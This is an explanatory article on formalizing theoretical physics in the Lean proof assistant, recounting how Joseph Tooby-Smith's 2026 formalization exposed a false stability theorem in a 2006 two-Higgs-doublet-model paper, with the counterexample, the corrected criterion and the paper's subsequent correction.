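# Formalizing theoretical physics in proof assistants, and the error found at Bath in March 2026

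## Proof assistants and the Higgs model behind the finding

Formalizing a mathematical result means writing it and its proof in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians have done this for decades, and a smaller number of physicists now do it for theoretical physics. In March 2026 one of them, Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath, announced that he had found an error while formalizing a widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel. The paper's main theorem gave a test for whether the energy in a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics has a lower limit. The theorem is false because some versions of the model pass the test even though their energy has no lower limit. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) says he chose the paper as a routine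 exercise. He knows of no earlier non-trivial error in a physics research paper that was found through formalization.

### How a proof assistant works

Proof assistants, also called interactive theorem provers, are the languages that make such checks possible. Examples are Rocq, Isabelle, Agda and Lean. Tooby-Smith used Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. An author writes definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, much as in a paper, but the software rejects any proof that has a gap. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but in practice there are far too many steps. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, runs to about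 500,000 lines and took about 20 work-years.

Everything in Lean has a type. A type resembles a set, and its members are called terms. For example, `37 : ℝ` means that 37 is a term of the type of real numbers. Physics can have its own types, such as a type of electric fields. Because Lean tracks the type of every expression, it can reject a formula that adds a vector to a number, just as a physicist would reject one that adds a length to a time.

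The same bookkeeping also handles proofs, because a proposition is itself a type and its terms are its proofs. Imperial College London's *Types and terms*, a page for students, illustrates this with two sums. The proposition 2 + 2 = 4 is a type with one term, its proof, while 2 + 2 = 5 is also a type but has no terms. A true proposition has only one term because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. A proof that P implies Q is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q.

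To prove a theorem, then, is to construct a term of the right type, and to check the proof is to check that the term has that type. Here is a complete example, adapted from Lean's official tutorial:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

In English, it reads, "Let p and q be propositions, and let h be a proof that p and q are both true. Then q and p are both true. For the proof, take the right half of h, which proves q, and then the left half, which proves p." The statement comes before the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after it. If an author put the two halves in the wrong order, the result would be a proof of "p and q". Its type would not match the statement, and Lean would report an error.

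Few people would want to write a long proof in this form, so Lean offers tactics, commands that build the term piece by piece while the screen shows what remains to be proved and which facts are available. A tactic might split a problem into cases or simplify an equation. Tactics also make a formal proof read a little more like one on paper. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, a paper about an AI system that proves theorems in Lean, proves the same small theorem with two tactics: `intro` names the propositions and the hypothesis, and `simp` completes the proof by simplification.

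However an author arrives at a proof, the finished term goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that makes the final check. This separation is the main reason to trust the result. Tactics are large, complicated programs, and some surely contain bugs, but a faulty tactic produces a faulty term, which the kernel rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a reader can therefore ignore possible mistakes in the search for a proof and rely on the checker alone. The kernel is also small enough for other programmers to write their own versions and run the same proof through them. But it has had bugs too. A release note from Lean (2026) describes one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a falsehood, and therefore of any theorem.

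### Axioms, "sorry" and Mathlib

The kernel checks that a conclusion follows from its premises, and some of those premises, the axioms, must be assumed without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. One allows a proof to pick an element from any type that has at least one. Another makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The third concerns grouping objects that a mathematician wants to treat as the same. An author can add further axioms in a single line, and Lean cannot test whether they are true or even consistent with each other. The Lean manual's chapter *Axioms* demonstrates the danger by adding a false axiom and deriving 2 = 5, which the kernel accepts because it does follow from that axiom.

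A more common gap is the word `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Authors use it to plan. They state the intermediate results an argument needs, write `sorry` under each, check that the main theorem would follow, and then replace each `sorry` with a proof, one at a time. Lean gives a warning but continues checking. `sorry` is implemented as an axiom that can prove any statement, so a theorem that depends on it remains unproved.

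According to Lean's manual, the editor puts a double check mark beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on still contains a `sorry`, so the dependence is easy to miss. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through earlier results. For a finished proof, the list should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

Mathlib, the community library of mathematics in Lean, supplies the real and complex numbers, vectors, matrices, limits and derivatives, along with the theorems about them, so that each project doesn't have to construct them again. Hales puts its size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of what graduate students learn. An author who needs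 the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it.

Both people and the kernel check what goes into Mathlib. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept contributions. The reviewers' judgement matters most for definitions, since the kernel can accept the wrong definition. Physics has its own library, Physlib, which builds on Mathlib.

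### Three kinds of correctness

A result in theoretical physics can be wrong in three ways: the derivation may not follow from the assumptions, the formal statement may not match what the physicist meant, or the assumptions may not describe nature. A proof assistant checks only whether the derivation follows from the assumptions.

A misstatement can be very small. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Although it looks right, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, because a proposition doesn't have to be true to be well formed.

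This slip would soon be noticed, because every attempt at a proof would fail. A slip that makes a statement too weak is harder to catch, because the proof still succeeds, perhaps suspiciously easily, and the author has a valid proof of the wrong statement. A formal statement is faithful if it matches the intended meaning of its source. The only way to establish this is for someone who understands the subject to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

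A proof assistant also does not prevent a physicist from choosing a starting point with no physical meaning, or assumptions that contradict one another, as Tooby-Smith (2025) warns in *A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics*. Contradictory assumptions are particularly awkward because they let Lean accept a proof of any conclusion. For example, a theorem about a particle might assume in one place that its mass is positive and in another that its mass is zero. `#print axioms` would not reveal the problem, because the contradiction is in the theorem's own hypotheses and not in an added axiom.

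Assumptions can be consistent and still be false of the world. Newton's law of gravity implies that a lone planet follows a fixed ellipse around the Sun, and a proof assistant would find no error in the derivation. But astronomers observed that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's law allows.

### The Higgs doublet and its energy

The 2006 paper is about the Higgs field. A field has a value at every point in space and time, as temperature does in a room. The value of the Higgs field is a pair of complex numbers called a doublet. Electrons, quarks and several other elementary particles get their masses from this field, and the Higgs boson, which physicists at CERN discovered in 2012, is a ripple in it. The question in the 2006 paper can be studied at one point at a time, so Tooby-Smith leaves out space and time and treats the doublet as a vector Φ with two complex components.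 Its length, ‖Φ‖, measures how strong the field is at that point.

A field stores energy, and the part of that energy which depends only on the field's value, and not on how the value changes from place to place, is the potential, V. In the Standard Model it has two terms:

V = m²‖Φ‖² + λ‖Φ‖⁴

The first term is the quadratic part, and the second is the quartic part. Both m² and λ are fixed numbers, and m² may be negative even though it is written as a square. Doubling the field multiplies the quadratic part by four and the quartic part by sixteen, so the quartic part dominates at large field values. If λ is positive, V eventually rises, whatever the value of m². If λ is negative, V eventually falls without limit. If λ is zero, only the quadratic part remains, and V has a lower limit if and only if m² is zero or positive.

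In its usual form, the Standard Model takes λ positive and m² negative. The energy is then lowest where ‖Φ‖² = −m²/2λ, so the field is nonzero even in empty space and can give mass to particles everywhere.

A potential that falls for ever would be a disaster for a theory. Physical systems tend to give up energy to their surroundings and settle into the lowest state they can reach. Physicists identify that state with empty space and describe particles as small disturbances of it. Without a lowest energy there is nothing to settle into: the field could keep growing and release energy without end, and the theory would have no stable empty space in which to put its particles. Hence the demand that V be bounded from below, meaning that some constant lies beneath all its values. Tooby-Smith calls such a potential stable, and he uses the word for nothing else. (Other physicists also speak of the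 stability of the vacuum, which concerns whether the universe sits at the lowest point of the potential or only in a local dip.)

In his Lean code the definition of stability takes one line:

```
∃ c : ℝ, ∀ H : TwoHiggsDoublet, c ≤ potential P H
```

A potential with parameters P is stable if there is a real number c such that, for every choice H of the two doublets, the potential is at least c. If "for every H" came before "there is a c", the definition would require only that each single value of the potential has some number at or below it, which is true of every potential, stable or not. Lean would accept that version too, and proving that all potentials satisfy it would be trivial, so only a person reading the definition would catch the mistake.

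The code mentions two doublets because the 2006 paper concerns the two-Higgs-doublet model, or 2HDM, which adds a second doublet to the one in the Standard Model. Nothing known forbids a second doublet, and several more ambitious theories require one, including the simplest versions of supersymmetry, which pairs each known particle with a heavier partner. Many such theories look like a 2HDM at low energies. A second doublet also allows matter and antimatter to behave differently in new ways, which might help explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. The model predicts five Higgs particles, which experimenters can look for. One doublet contains four real numbers; three become part of the W and Z particles, which carry the weak force, and the fourth appears as the Higgs boson. Two doublets contain eight, of which three again become part of the W and Z, leaving five.

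The price is a more complicated potential. The quadratic part is now

V₂ = m₁₁²‖Φ₁‖² + m₂₂²‖Φ₂‖² − 2 Re(m₁₂² Φ₁†Φ₂)

where Φ₁†Φ₂ is the inner product of the two doublets, a complex number that measures how far they point the same way, and Re takes its real part. The quartic part, V₄, has seven coefficients, λ₁ to λ₇, that multiply products of four field components. Since some of the coefficients are complex, it takes fourteen real numbers to specify a potential. Many choices of those numbers give an unstable one, and physicists use stability to discard them before any comparison with experiment. Ferreira, Haber and Santos (2015), in *Preserving the validity of the two-Higgs-doublet model up to the Planck scale*, for instance, examined how the model's parameters are limited if its potential is to remain stable up to the enormous energies at which physicists expect quantum effects of gravity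 to matter.

The case of one doublet suggests how to look for a usable test of stability. If the proportions of all the field components are fixed, which amounts to choosing a direction, only the overall strength can vary. As it grows, the sign of the quartic part determines whether the potential is bounded below along that direction, or the sign of the quadratic part does if the quartic part is zero. If the quartic part is positive in every direction, the potential is stable whatever the quadratic part is, which is why many authors look only at the quartic part. But if the quartic part is zero in some direction, the potential can have a lowest value along each direction while those lowest values have no lower bound across all directions. The 2006 theorem does not account for this possibility.

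## The 2006 stability theorem and the counterexample to it

The stability of a potential with two doublets depends on its values at every choice of the doublets' eight real components. *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, the 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, reduces these eight numbers to four. It then separates one of the four, the overall strength of the fields, from the other three, which fix a direction. Tooby-Smith checked these steps in Lean and found them correct. The error is in the next step, where the paper considers each direction separately instead of considering all directions together.

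The analysis is classical, so it ignores quantum corrections to the potential. Maniatis and colleagues cite earlier work in which physicists concluded that a consistent quantum theory needs a classically stable potential.

### From two doublets to a point in a ball

The doublets enter the potential only through their inner products: the squared lengths ‖Φ₁‖² and ‖Φ₂‖², which are real, and Φ₁†Φ₂, which is complex. That makes four real numbers. The quadratic part V₂ already has this form, and in the usual convention the quartic part is

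V₄ = ½λ₁‖Φ₁‖⁴ + ½λ₂‖Φ₂‖⁴ + λ₃‖Φ₁‖²‖Φ₂‖² + λ₄|Φ₁†Φ₂|² + Re[λ₅(Φ₁†Φ₂)² + 2λ₆‖Φ₁‖²Φ₁†Φ₂ + 2λ₇‖Φ₂‖²Φ₁†Φ₂]

The other four real numbers drop out because of gauge symmetry. Certain rotations, applied to both doublets at once, change the description of a physical state but not the state itself, so they can't change its energy.

The inner products fit into a 2×2 table called the Gram matrix, with the two squared lengths on the diagonal and Φ₁†Φ₂ and its complex conjugate in the other two places. It is easier to work with four real combinations of the entries:

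K₀ = ‖Φ₁‖² + ‖Φ₂‖²

K₁ = 2 Re Φ₁†Φ₂

K₂ = 2 Im Φ₁†Φ₂

K₃ = ‖Φ₁‖² − ‖Φ₂‖²

K₀ measures the total strength of the fields. The other three form an ordinary vector **K** in three dimensions.

Some sets of four numbers cannot come from any pair of doublets. K₀ is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. A short calculation also gives

K₀² − |**K**|² = 4(‖Φ₁‖²‖Φ₂‖² − |Φ₁†Φ₂|²)

and the right-hand side is never negative either, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Hence |**K**| ≤ K₀.

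These are the only restrictions. If a is positive and |z|² ≤ ab, the doublets Φ₁ = (√a, 0) and Φ₂ = (z/√a, √(b − |z|²/a)) satisfy ‖Φ₁‖² = a, ‖Φ₂‖² = b and Φ₁†Φ₂ = z. If a is zero, so is z, and Φ₁ = 0 and Φ₂ = (√b, 0) satisfy the same equations. Without this converse, the change of variables would be unsafe, because a potential might decrease without bound only at values of K₀ and **K** that no fields can produce.

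In the new variables the potential is a quadratic polynomial:

V = ξ₀K₀ + **ξ**·**K** + η₀₀K₀² + 2K₀ **η**·**K** + **K**·E**K**

The number ξ₀ and the vector **ξ** come from the three mass parameters m₁₁², m₂₂² and m₁₂². The number η₀₀, the vector **η** and the symmetric 3×3 matrix E come from λ₁ to λ₇. Together they contain fourteen real numbers, as before. (By mixing the two doublets with each other, one can rotate **K** until E is diagonal, which leaves eleven.)

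The last step divides out the strength. K₀ is zero only when both fields vanish, and then V is zero too. Everywhere else one can define **k** = **K**/K₀, a vector of length at most 1, and write

V = K₀ J₂(**k**) + K₀² J₄(**k**)

where J₂(**k**) = ξ₀ + **ξ**·**k** and J₄(**k**) = η₀₀ + 2**η**·**k** + **k**·E**k**.

Doubling both doublets multiplies K₀ by four and leaves **k** unchanged, so **k** gives the direction of the fields and K₀ their strength. The possible directions fill a solid ball of radius 1. On its surface, one doublet is a multiple of the other, possibly zero. At its centre, the two have equal length and are orthogonal. At the point (1, 0, 0) they are equal, because ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖² = K₀ − K₁ is zero there.

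### Condition C and Theorem 1

For a fixed direction, J₂ and J₄ are just two numbers, and V is a simple function of K₀. When J₄ is not zero, completing the square gives

V = J₄ (K₀ + J₂/2J₄)² − J₂²/4J₄

If J₄ is positive, this is a parabola that opens upwards. When J₂ is zero or positive, the lowest value of V is 0, at K₀ = 0, since K₀ cannot be negative. When J₂ is negative, V falls to a minimum of −J₂²/4J₄ at K₀ = −J₂/2J₄ and then rises. The other cases are the same as for a single doublet. If J₄ is negative, V has no lower limit. If J₄ is zero, V is a straight line with slope J₂ and has a lower limit only if J₂ is not negative.

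Tooby-Smith gave the name condition C to the requirement that comes out of these cases:

*For every **k** with |**k**| ≤ 1, either J₄(**k**) > 0, or J₄(**k**) = 0 and J₂(**k**) ≥ 0.*

It is an exact test of whether V has a lower limit along each direction. Maniatis and colleagues took it to be an exact test of stability, reasoning that it determines how V behaves as K₀ grows "in all possible directions".

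The theorem is right that every stable potential satisfies condition C, because a potential with a lower limit everywhere also has one along each direction. Tooby-Smith proved this part in Lean. The error is that some unstable potentials also satisfy condition C.

Condition C refers to infinitely many directions, and Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper turns it into a finite calculation. To make sure that J₄ is nowhere negative, it is enough to look at its lowest value, which J₄ takes at a stationary point, either inside the ball or on the surface. The stationary points on the surface are the solutions of

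(E − u)**k** = −**η**, with |**k**| = 1

where u is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown that accounts for the restriction to the surface. The same equation with u = 0 and |**k**| < 1 gives the stationary points inside. Solving for **k** and putting the result back into J₄ leaves a function of u alone:

f(u) = u + η₀₀ − **η**·(E − u)⁻¹**η**

At each stationary point, f equals J₄. Its derivative f′(u) equals 1 − |**k**|², so it is zero for points on the surface and positive for points inside. To find the lowest value of J₄, it is therefore enough to check u = 0, the zeros of f′ (at most six), and some special values of u at which E − u has no inverse. A second function, g(u), gives J₂ at the same points. Theorem 1 depends only on the signs of f at these values and, wherever f is zero, the sign of J₂.

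This reworking loses nothing, because if J₄ is never negative, any direction in which it vanishes is a minimum and so is already on the list. But the theorem is correct only if condition C is correct.

The result was attractive because a physicist who knew the fourteen parameters could decide whether the potential was stable by finding the roots of one polynomial and checking a few signs, without having to find a lower bound for it.

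### One constant for all directions

Stability and condition C differ in where that constant appears. Written with −c as the lower limit, they are:

Stability: there is a c such that, for every **k** and every K₀, V ≥ −c.

Condition C: for every **k** there is a c such that, for every K₀, V ≥ −c.

In the second sentence, c may depend on **k**. Each direction has its own lower limit, and those limits can get lower without bound as **k** varies. Similarly, every well in an endless row can have a bottom even if there is no limit to how deep the wells get.

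In Tooby-Smith's Lean definition of stability, "there is a c" comes before the choice of the doublets, so the same c must work for all of them. In Condition C, it comes after the direction and before the strength, so c can depend on the direction. If the definition of stability had used that order, the 2006 claim would have passed the check.

On paper, a phrase such as "in all possible directions" leaves the order of the quantifiers unclear. In Lean the order is part of the statement, and it also determines how a proof must go. To prove that some c exists, one has to supply a c and prove that it works. Someone deriving stability from condition C must therefore choose c before any direction is given, but condition C provides only a separate number for each direction. Getting a single c from those numbers requires a further argument, and for some potentials no such argument exists.

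### The counterexample

Tooby-Smith's counterexample has m₁₁² = m₂₂² = 0 and m₁₂² = i, with λ₁ to λ₅ all equal to 2 and λ₆ = λ₇ = −2. With these values the long formula for the potential collapses to

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴

The quartic part is a fourth power, so it is never negative. It vanishes only when the two doublets are equal. In that case Φ₁†Φ₂ is the real number ‖Φ₁‖², so the quadratic part vanishes too. Tooby-Smith expects that many readers would think such a potential is stable.

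In terms of K₀ and **K** it is even shorter:

V = K₂ + (K₀ − K₁)²

Dividing out the strength gives J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². Condition C holds because J₄ is never negative and is zero only where k₁ = 1. Inside a ball of radius 1, k₁ = 1 implies k₂ = 0, so J₂ is also zero there.

Yet V has no lower limit. To see this, fix K₂ at some large negative number −L, set K₃ to zero, and stay on the surface of the ball, where K₀² = K₁² + K₂². Then

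K₀ − K₁ = L²/(K₀ + K₁)

If K₀ and K₁ grow together, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and V approaches −L. Since L can be arbitrarily large, V has no lower bound.

The same thing can be followed direction by direction. Take two doublets of equal length that differ only by a phase:

Φ₁ = A(1, 0), Φ₂ = A e^(−iθ)(1, 0)

Their direction is **k** = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0), and their strength is K₀ = 2A². Along this direction J₂ = −sin θ and J₄ = (1 − cos θ)², so by the completed square the lowest value of V is

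−sin²θ / 4(1 − cos θ)² = −¼ cot²(θ/2)

For a few angles the numbers are:

| θ | J₂ | J₄ | K₀ at the lowest point | Lowest value of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 | 0.21 | 2.0 | −0.84 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.000025 | 2,000 | −99.8 |
| 0.01 | −0.010 | 0.0000000025 | 2,000,000 | −10,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

Every row has a lowest value, as condition C requires. These lowest values fall without limit as θ approaches 0, but at θ = 0 itself, V is exactly zero at every strength. Examining only the direction in which J₄ vanishes would therefore not reveal the arbitrarily low values in nearby directions.

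A formal proof of instability must show that, for every real number c, some pair of doublets gives a potential below c. Here it is enough to choose θ so that cot(θ/2) = 2√(|c| + 1). The lowest value of the potential along that direction is then −(|c| + 1), which is less than c. Tooby-Smith's Lean proof reaches the same value with a slightly more complicated pair of doublets.

Along any straight line out from zero field, V eventually rises or stays flat. V keeps falling only if the fields follow a curve that bends towards (1, 0, 0) as it goes outwards, with K₀ growing roughly as 2/θ³.

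Theorem 1 fares no better than condition C on this potential. Here **η** = (−1, 0, 0), and E has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the top left corner, so the equations for the stationary points on the surface are

(1 − u)k₁ = 1, uk₂ = 0, uk₃ = 0, with |**k**| = 1

They have two solutions. One is u = 2 with **k** = (−1, 0, 0), where J₄ is 4. The other is u = 0 with **k** = (1, 0, 0), where J₄ and J₂ are both 0. There are no stationary points inside the ball. All the signs are therefore as the theorem requires, so according to the theorem the potential is stable.

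A physicist who accepted that verdict would get a wrong answer from the method in the later sections of the 2006 paper, which look for the state of lowest energy among the stationary points of V itself. That method is sound if a lowest energy exists. For this potential, the only stationary point is zero field, where V = 0, but V is negative at other field values, so the method would wrongly identify zero field as the state of lowest energy.

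### Why only the marginal case fails

The counterexample shows that the step from each direction to all directions can fail, but for most potentials it succeeds because the ball of directions is compact, meaning that it includes its surface and does not extend to infinity. Any continuous function on a compact set reaches a lowest value at some point, so if the function is positive everywhere, its lowest value is positive too. On a set that is not compact, a function can be positive everywhere and still come arbitrarily close to zero, as 1/x does for large x.

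The depth of a direction is how far V falls below zero along it. The depth is J₂²/4J₄ if J₂ is negative, and zero otherwise. A potential that satisfies condition C is stable exactly when its depths have a common upper limit. Since |J₂| has a maximum, M, on the ball, the depths can grow without limit only if J₄ comes arbitrarily close to zero in directions where J₂ is negative.

In the strong case, J₄ is positive in every direction. By compactness, it has a minimum m > 0, so the depth in any direction is at most M²/(4m), and the potential is stable.

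In the weak case J₄ vanishes in some directions, but J₂ is strictly positive in all of those directions. The directions in which J₂ is zero or negative form a closed part of the ball, so compactness applies to them as well. J₄ is positive on all of them and so has a positive minimum there, which again limits the depths. In the remaining directions J₂ is positive and the depth is zero.

In the marginal case, J₄ and J₂ vanish together in some direction. That direction belongs to the set where J₄ was supposed to be positive, so J₄ has no positive minimum on that set and the argument fails. Near such a direction, the depth is a ratio of two quantities that both approach zero, so it need not stay bounded. In the counterexample, J₂ is about −θ near the critical direction, while J₄ is about θ⁴/4, because moving sideways by θ along the curved surface changes k₁ by only θ²/2. The depth is then about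 1/θ².

Some marginal potentials are stable. An example is

V = −‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖² + ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖⁴

which is x² − x with x = ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖², and so never falls below −¼. Its J₄ is the same (1 − k₁)² as in the counterexample. Its J₂ is −(1 − k₁), which also vanishes in the direction (1, 0, 0). Condition C and Theorem 1 consult J₂ only in directions where J₄ is zero, and there the two potentials agree, so neither test can tell the stable one from the unstable one. To separate them, one has to look at how quickly J₂ and J₄ approach zero nearby.

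In an early draft of the 2006 paper, Maniatis and colleagues required J₂ to be strictly positive wherever J₄ vanishes, which is enough to make V grow without limit in every direction. That condition admits only the strong and weak cases, so it never passes an unstable potential, but it wrongly rejects some stable ones, including the example just given. The theorem that Tooby-Smith examined requires only J₂ ≥ 0, which also admits the marginal case.

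The draft applies its weaker condition, which allows the quartic part J₄ to vanish in some directions, to the Higgs potential of the simplest supersymmetric model. For another model, with nine parameters, it uses the stronger condition that J₄ be positive everywhere and obtains explicit inequalities for the quartic coefficients. The error does not affect this second result, which relies only on the stronger condition.

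### A criterion that works

In place of condition C, Tooby-Smith proved a criterion that keeps the constant:

*A potential is stable if and only if there is a number c ≥ 0 such that, for every **k** with |**k**| ≤ 1, J₄(**k**) ≥ 0 and, wherever J₂(**k**) is negative, J₂(**k**)² ≤ 4c J₄(**k**).*

The proof uses the same completed square as before. Suppose first that the potential is stable, with V ≥ −c. Since V is zero at zero field, c cannot be negative. J₄ cannot be negative in any direction, because V would then fall without limit along it. Now take a direction with J₂ negative. J₄ cannot be zero there, because V would then fall linearly without limit, so J₄ is positive. Then K₀ = −J₂/(2J₄) is positive, and some pair of doublets attains it. At this K₀, V equals −J₂²/(4J₄). Since V ≥ −c, J₂² ≤ 4c J₄.

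For the converse, suppose some c satisfies the criterion. In a direction where J₂ ≥ 0, neither term of V is negative, so V ≥ 0 ≥ −c. In a direction where J₂ < 0, J₂² is positive, so the inequality J₂² ≤ 4c J₄ requires J₄ > 0. Completing the square then gives V ≥ −J₂²/(4J₄) ≥ −c. The same c works for every direction, as stability requires.

The smallest c that satisfies the criterion equals the greatest depth of the potential, so the criterion also shows how low the energy can go. For the stable marginal example, the condition is (1 − k₁)² ≤ 4c(1 − k₁)², which c = ¼ satisfies. For the counterexample, it is k₂² ≤ 4c(1 − k₁)² wherever k₂ is negative. In the directions listed in the table, c must therefore be at least ¼ cot²(θ/2) for every small θ, but no finite c is large enough because this bound grows without limit as θ approaches 0.

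Tooby-Smith formalized this criterion and each step leading to it: the potential in terms of the Gram matrix, stability in terms of K₀ and **K**, and the functions J₂ and J₄. For the counterexample, Lean checked the short formula for V, the expressions for J₂ and J₄, and the proof of instability. (In the code, J₂ appears as `k 1` because Lean numbers vector components from zero.) A final theorem combines these results and states that some potential satisfies condition C but is not stable.

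The code does not include Theorem 1. Tooby-Smith saw little benefit in writing out f, g and the list of stationary points only to refute a reworking of condition C. The proof assistant checked the refutation of condition C, and a short argument on paper then shows that the theorem is false. He did not use AI extensively in the work. The 2006 paper has since been corrected by its authors.

The new criterion is harder to use than the old one would have been. The definition of stability involves a constant and eight real numbers. Changing to K₀ and **k** reduces the eight real numbers to four, and the new criterion eliminates K₀, leaving the constant and three real numbers. Condition C would have eliminated the constant too. When Tooby-Smith announced the error, he left open whether a correct criterion could be simpler and invited readers to contribute an answer to Physlib.

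The criterion consists of polynomial inequalities in real numbers, so a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski guarantees an equivalent test on the fourteen parameters alone, with no "for every" or "there is". But the general methods for finding such a test tend to produce enormous formulas, and a physicist needs one short enough to use.

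## How the paper was corrected, and what one error can show

Tooby-Smith posted his finding as a preprint on 9 March 2026. Maniatis and colleagues accepted it and wrote a correction for the *European Physical Journal C*, which had published their paper twenty years earlier. According to the notice, *Correction* (2026), the journal received their text on 16 April, accepted it on 15 June and published it on 6 July, just under four months after the preprint. The four physicists also revised the copy of their paper on the preprint server arXiv, adding a footnote that thanks Tooby-Smith for pointing out a missing condition.

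### The corrected theorem

The missing condition concerns the marginal case, in which J₂ and J₄ are both zero in some direction. Maniatis and colleagues now call such a potential stable only if a single number c satisfies J₂² ≤ 4c J₄ in every direction where J₂ is negative. Tooby-Smith had proved this criterion in Lean.

Theorem 1 still settles every case except the marginal one with a short list of signs. If the signs place a potential in the marginal case, a physicist now has to check the inequality as well. Tooby-Smith's counterexample is now classed as marginal and fails the inequality. The corrected theorem is harder to apply in the marginal case, because the inequality must hold in infinitely many directions and Maniatis and colleagues give no finite calculation for checking it.

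They also narrowed the later sections of the paper, which locate the state of lowest energy, to the strong and weak cases. In these cases, the potential rises without limit along every path to infinite field strength, including curved paths, so it must reach a lowest value. But a marginal potential may have a lower bound that it never reaches.

The simplest supersymmetric model provides an example. Maniatis and colleagues derive its stability condition, an inequality between mass parameters:

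|m₃²| < |μ|² + ½(m₁² + m₂²)

If the two sides are equal, the potential is marginal, and a few lines of algebra give

V ≥ ½(m₁² − m₂²)K₃ + ⅛(g² + g′²)K₃²

Here g and g′ measure the strength of the electroweak forces, and K₃ is the difference between the squared lengths of the two doublets. The right-hand side is a parabola that opens upwards, so V is bounded from below. But if m₃² is not zero and m₁² differs from m₂², V approaches the bottom of the parabola only as the fields grow without limit. Under Tooby-Smith's definition, this potential is stable, yet it has no state of lowest energy that could serve as empty space.

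### Effects on later work

Tooby-Smith describes the 2006 paper as widely cited and as a standard reference for the stability of the two-Higgs-doublet model. But he expects the error to have little effect on later results, because many authors consider only the quartic part of the potential, which the error does not affect, and because the theorem fails only on the boundary between stable and unstable potentials. He also does not believe that the error seriously affects the paper's results on symmetry breaking and particle masses. He bases these judgments on the nature of the error and offers no survey of the papers that cite the theorem.

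The reasoning is sound but limited. A potential lies on the boundary only if its parameters satisfy exact equations, so a physicist who draws the fourteen parameters at random will almost never get one. Exact equations usually come from a symmetry or a deliberate choice, and in two natural families of models condition C happens to give the right answer. One is the supersymmetric model just described, which is bounded from below even when the two sides are equal. The other consists of models without mass terms, which physicists study in the hope of explaining masses through quantum corrections. In those models J₂ is zero everywhere, so V can be negative only if J₄ is. Condition C gives the wrong answer only if the mass terms are tuned more delicately, as in the counterexample.

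Some physicists who work on such tests have already taken note of the error. In *Assessing boundedness from below in the Z2 × Z2-symmetric three-Higgs-doublet model*, Jurčiukonis, Lavoura and Milagre (2026) study potentials with three doublets. The general quartic part has 45 real couplings for three doublets, compared with ten for two, and no complete test in terms of the couplings is known. In a footnote, they consider allowing V₄ to vanish and requiring V₂ ≥ 0 wherever it does, which restates condition C. They warn that this "may be tricky", cite Tooby-Smith, and require V₄ > 0 instead.

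Their choice is safe, but it excludes some stable potentials, including that of the simplest supersymmetric model. The exclusion does little harm to their work. Jurčiukonis and colleagues offer a computer program that tests the symmetric potentials they examine against longer and longer lists of necessary conditions. The program can pass an unstable potential, and they regard an accuracy well above 99% as a success. Someone who works to that standard would hardly notice an error confined to the boundary.

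### Was it the first?

Tooby-Smith believes this to be the first non-trivial error in a research-level physics paper found through formalization. The closest case he mentions involves the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, from quantum information theory. In the lemma's setting, an observer receives many copies of a quantum system and must decide whether they are in a given state or in one from some reference set, such as the unentangled states. The lemma gives the rate at which the chance of one kind of mistake falls as the number of copies grows. In 2025 Alex Meiburg, Leonardo Lessa and Rodolfo Soldati formalized a proof of it in Lean.

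That episode involved a serious error, but formalization did not uncover it. According to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026), the gap in the original argument was found first, and the formalization then checked a corrected proof, exposing only minor further imprecisions. The claim to be first therefore still holds, though it depends on the word "non-trivial".

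Older work is harder to rule out. Physicists and computer scientists have been formalizing physics for more than a decade. Krippendorf and colleagues list proofs about optical systems, work on quantum optics, parts of special relativity in Rocq, and derivations from chemical physics and thermodynamics in Lean. Others have used Isabelle and another proof assistant, HOL Light, for relativity and optics. Much of this work verified engineering models or rebuilt established theory, so it had fewer chances to refute a recent theorem. But someone who found a mistake might have mentioned it only in passing, in a computer science paper that few physicists read.

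Mathematicians are used to formalization exposing errors. On the mailing list for Isabelle users, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, compared examples with Manuel Eberl and other colleagues. Eberl wrote that formalizing any non-trivial paper proof will probably turn up mistakes, gaps or missing cases, and he thought this was at most a slight exaggeration. He added that most are easy to fix and that people rarely publish them. Even when a mistake is more serious, he estimated that the original authors answer a polite email only about half the time. Paulson suggested that someone should keep a log of these errors. Without one, calling an error the "first" can only mean that it is the first somebody published and recognised as such.

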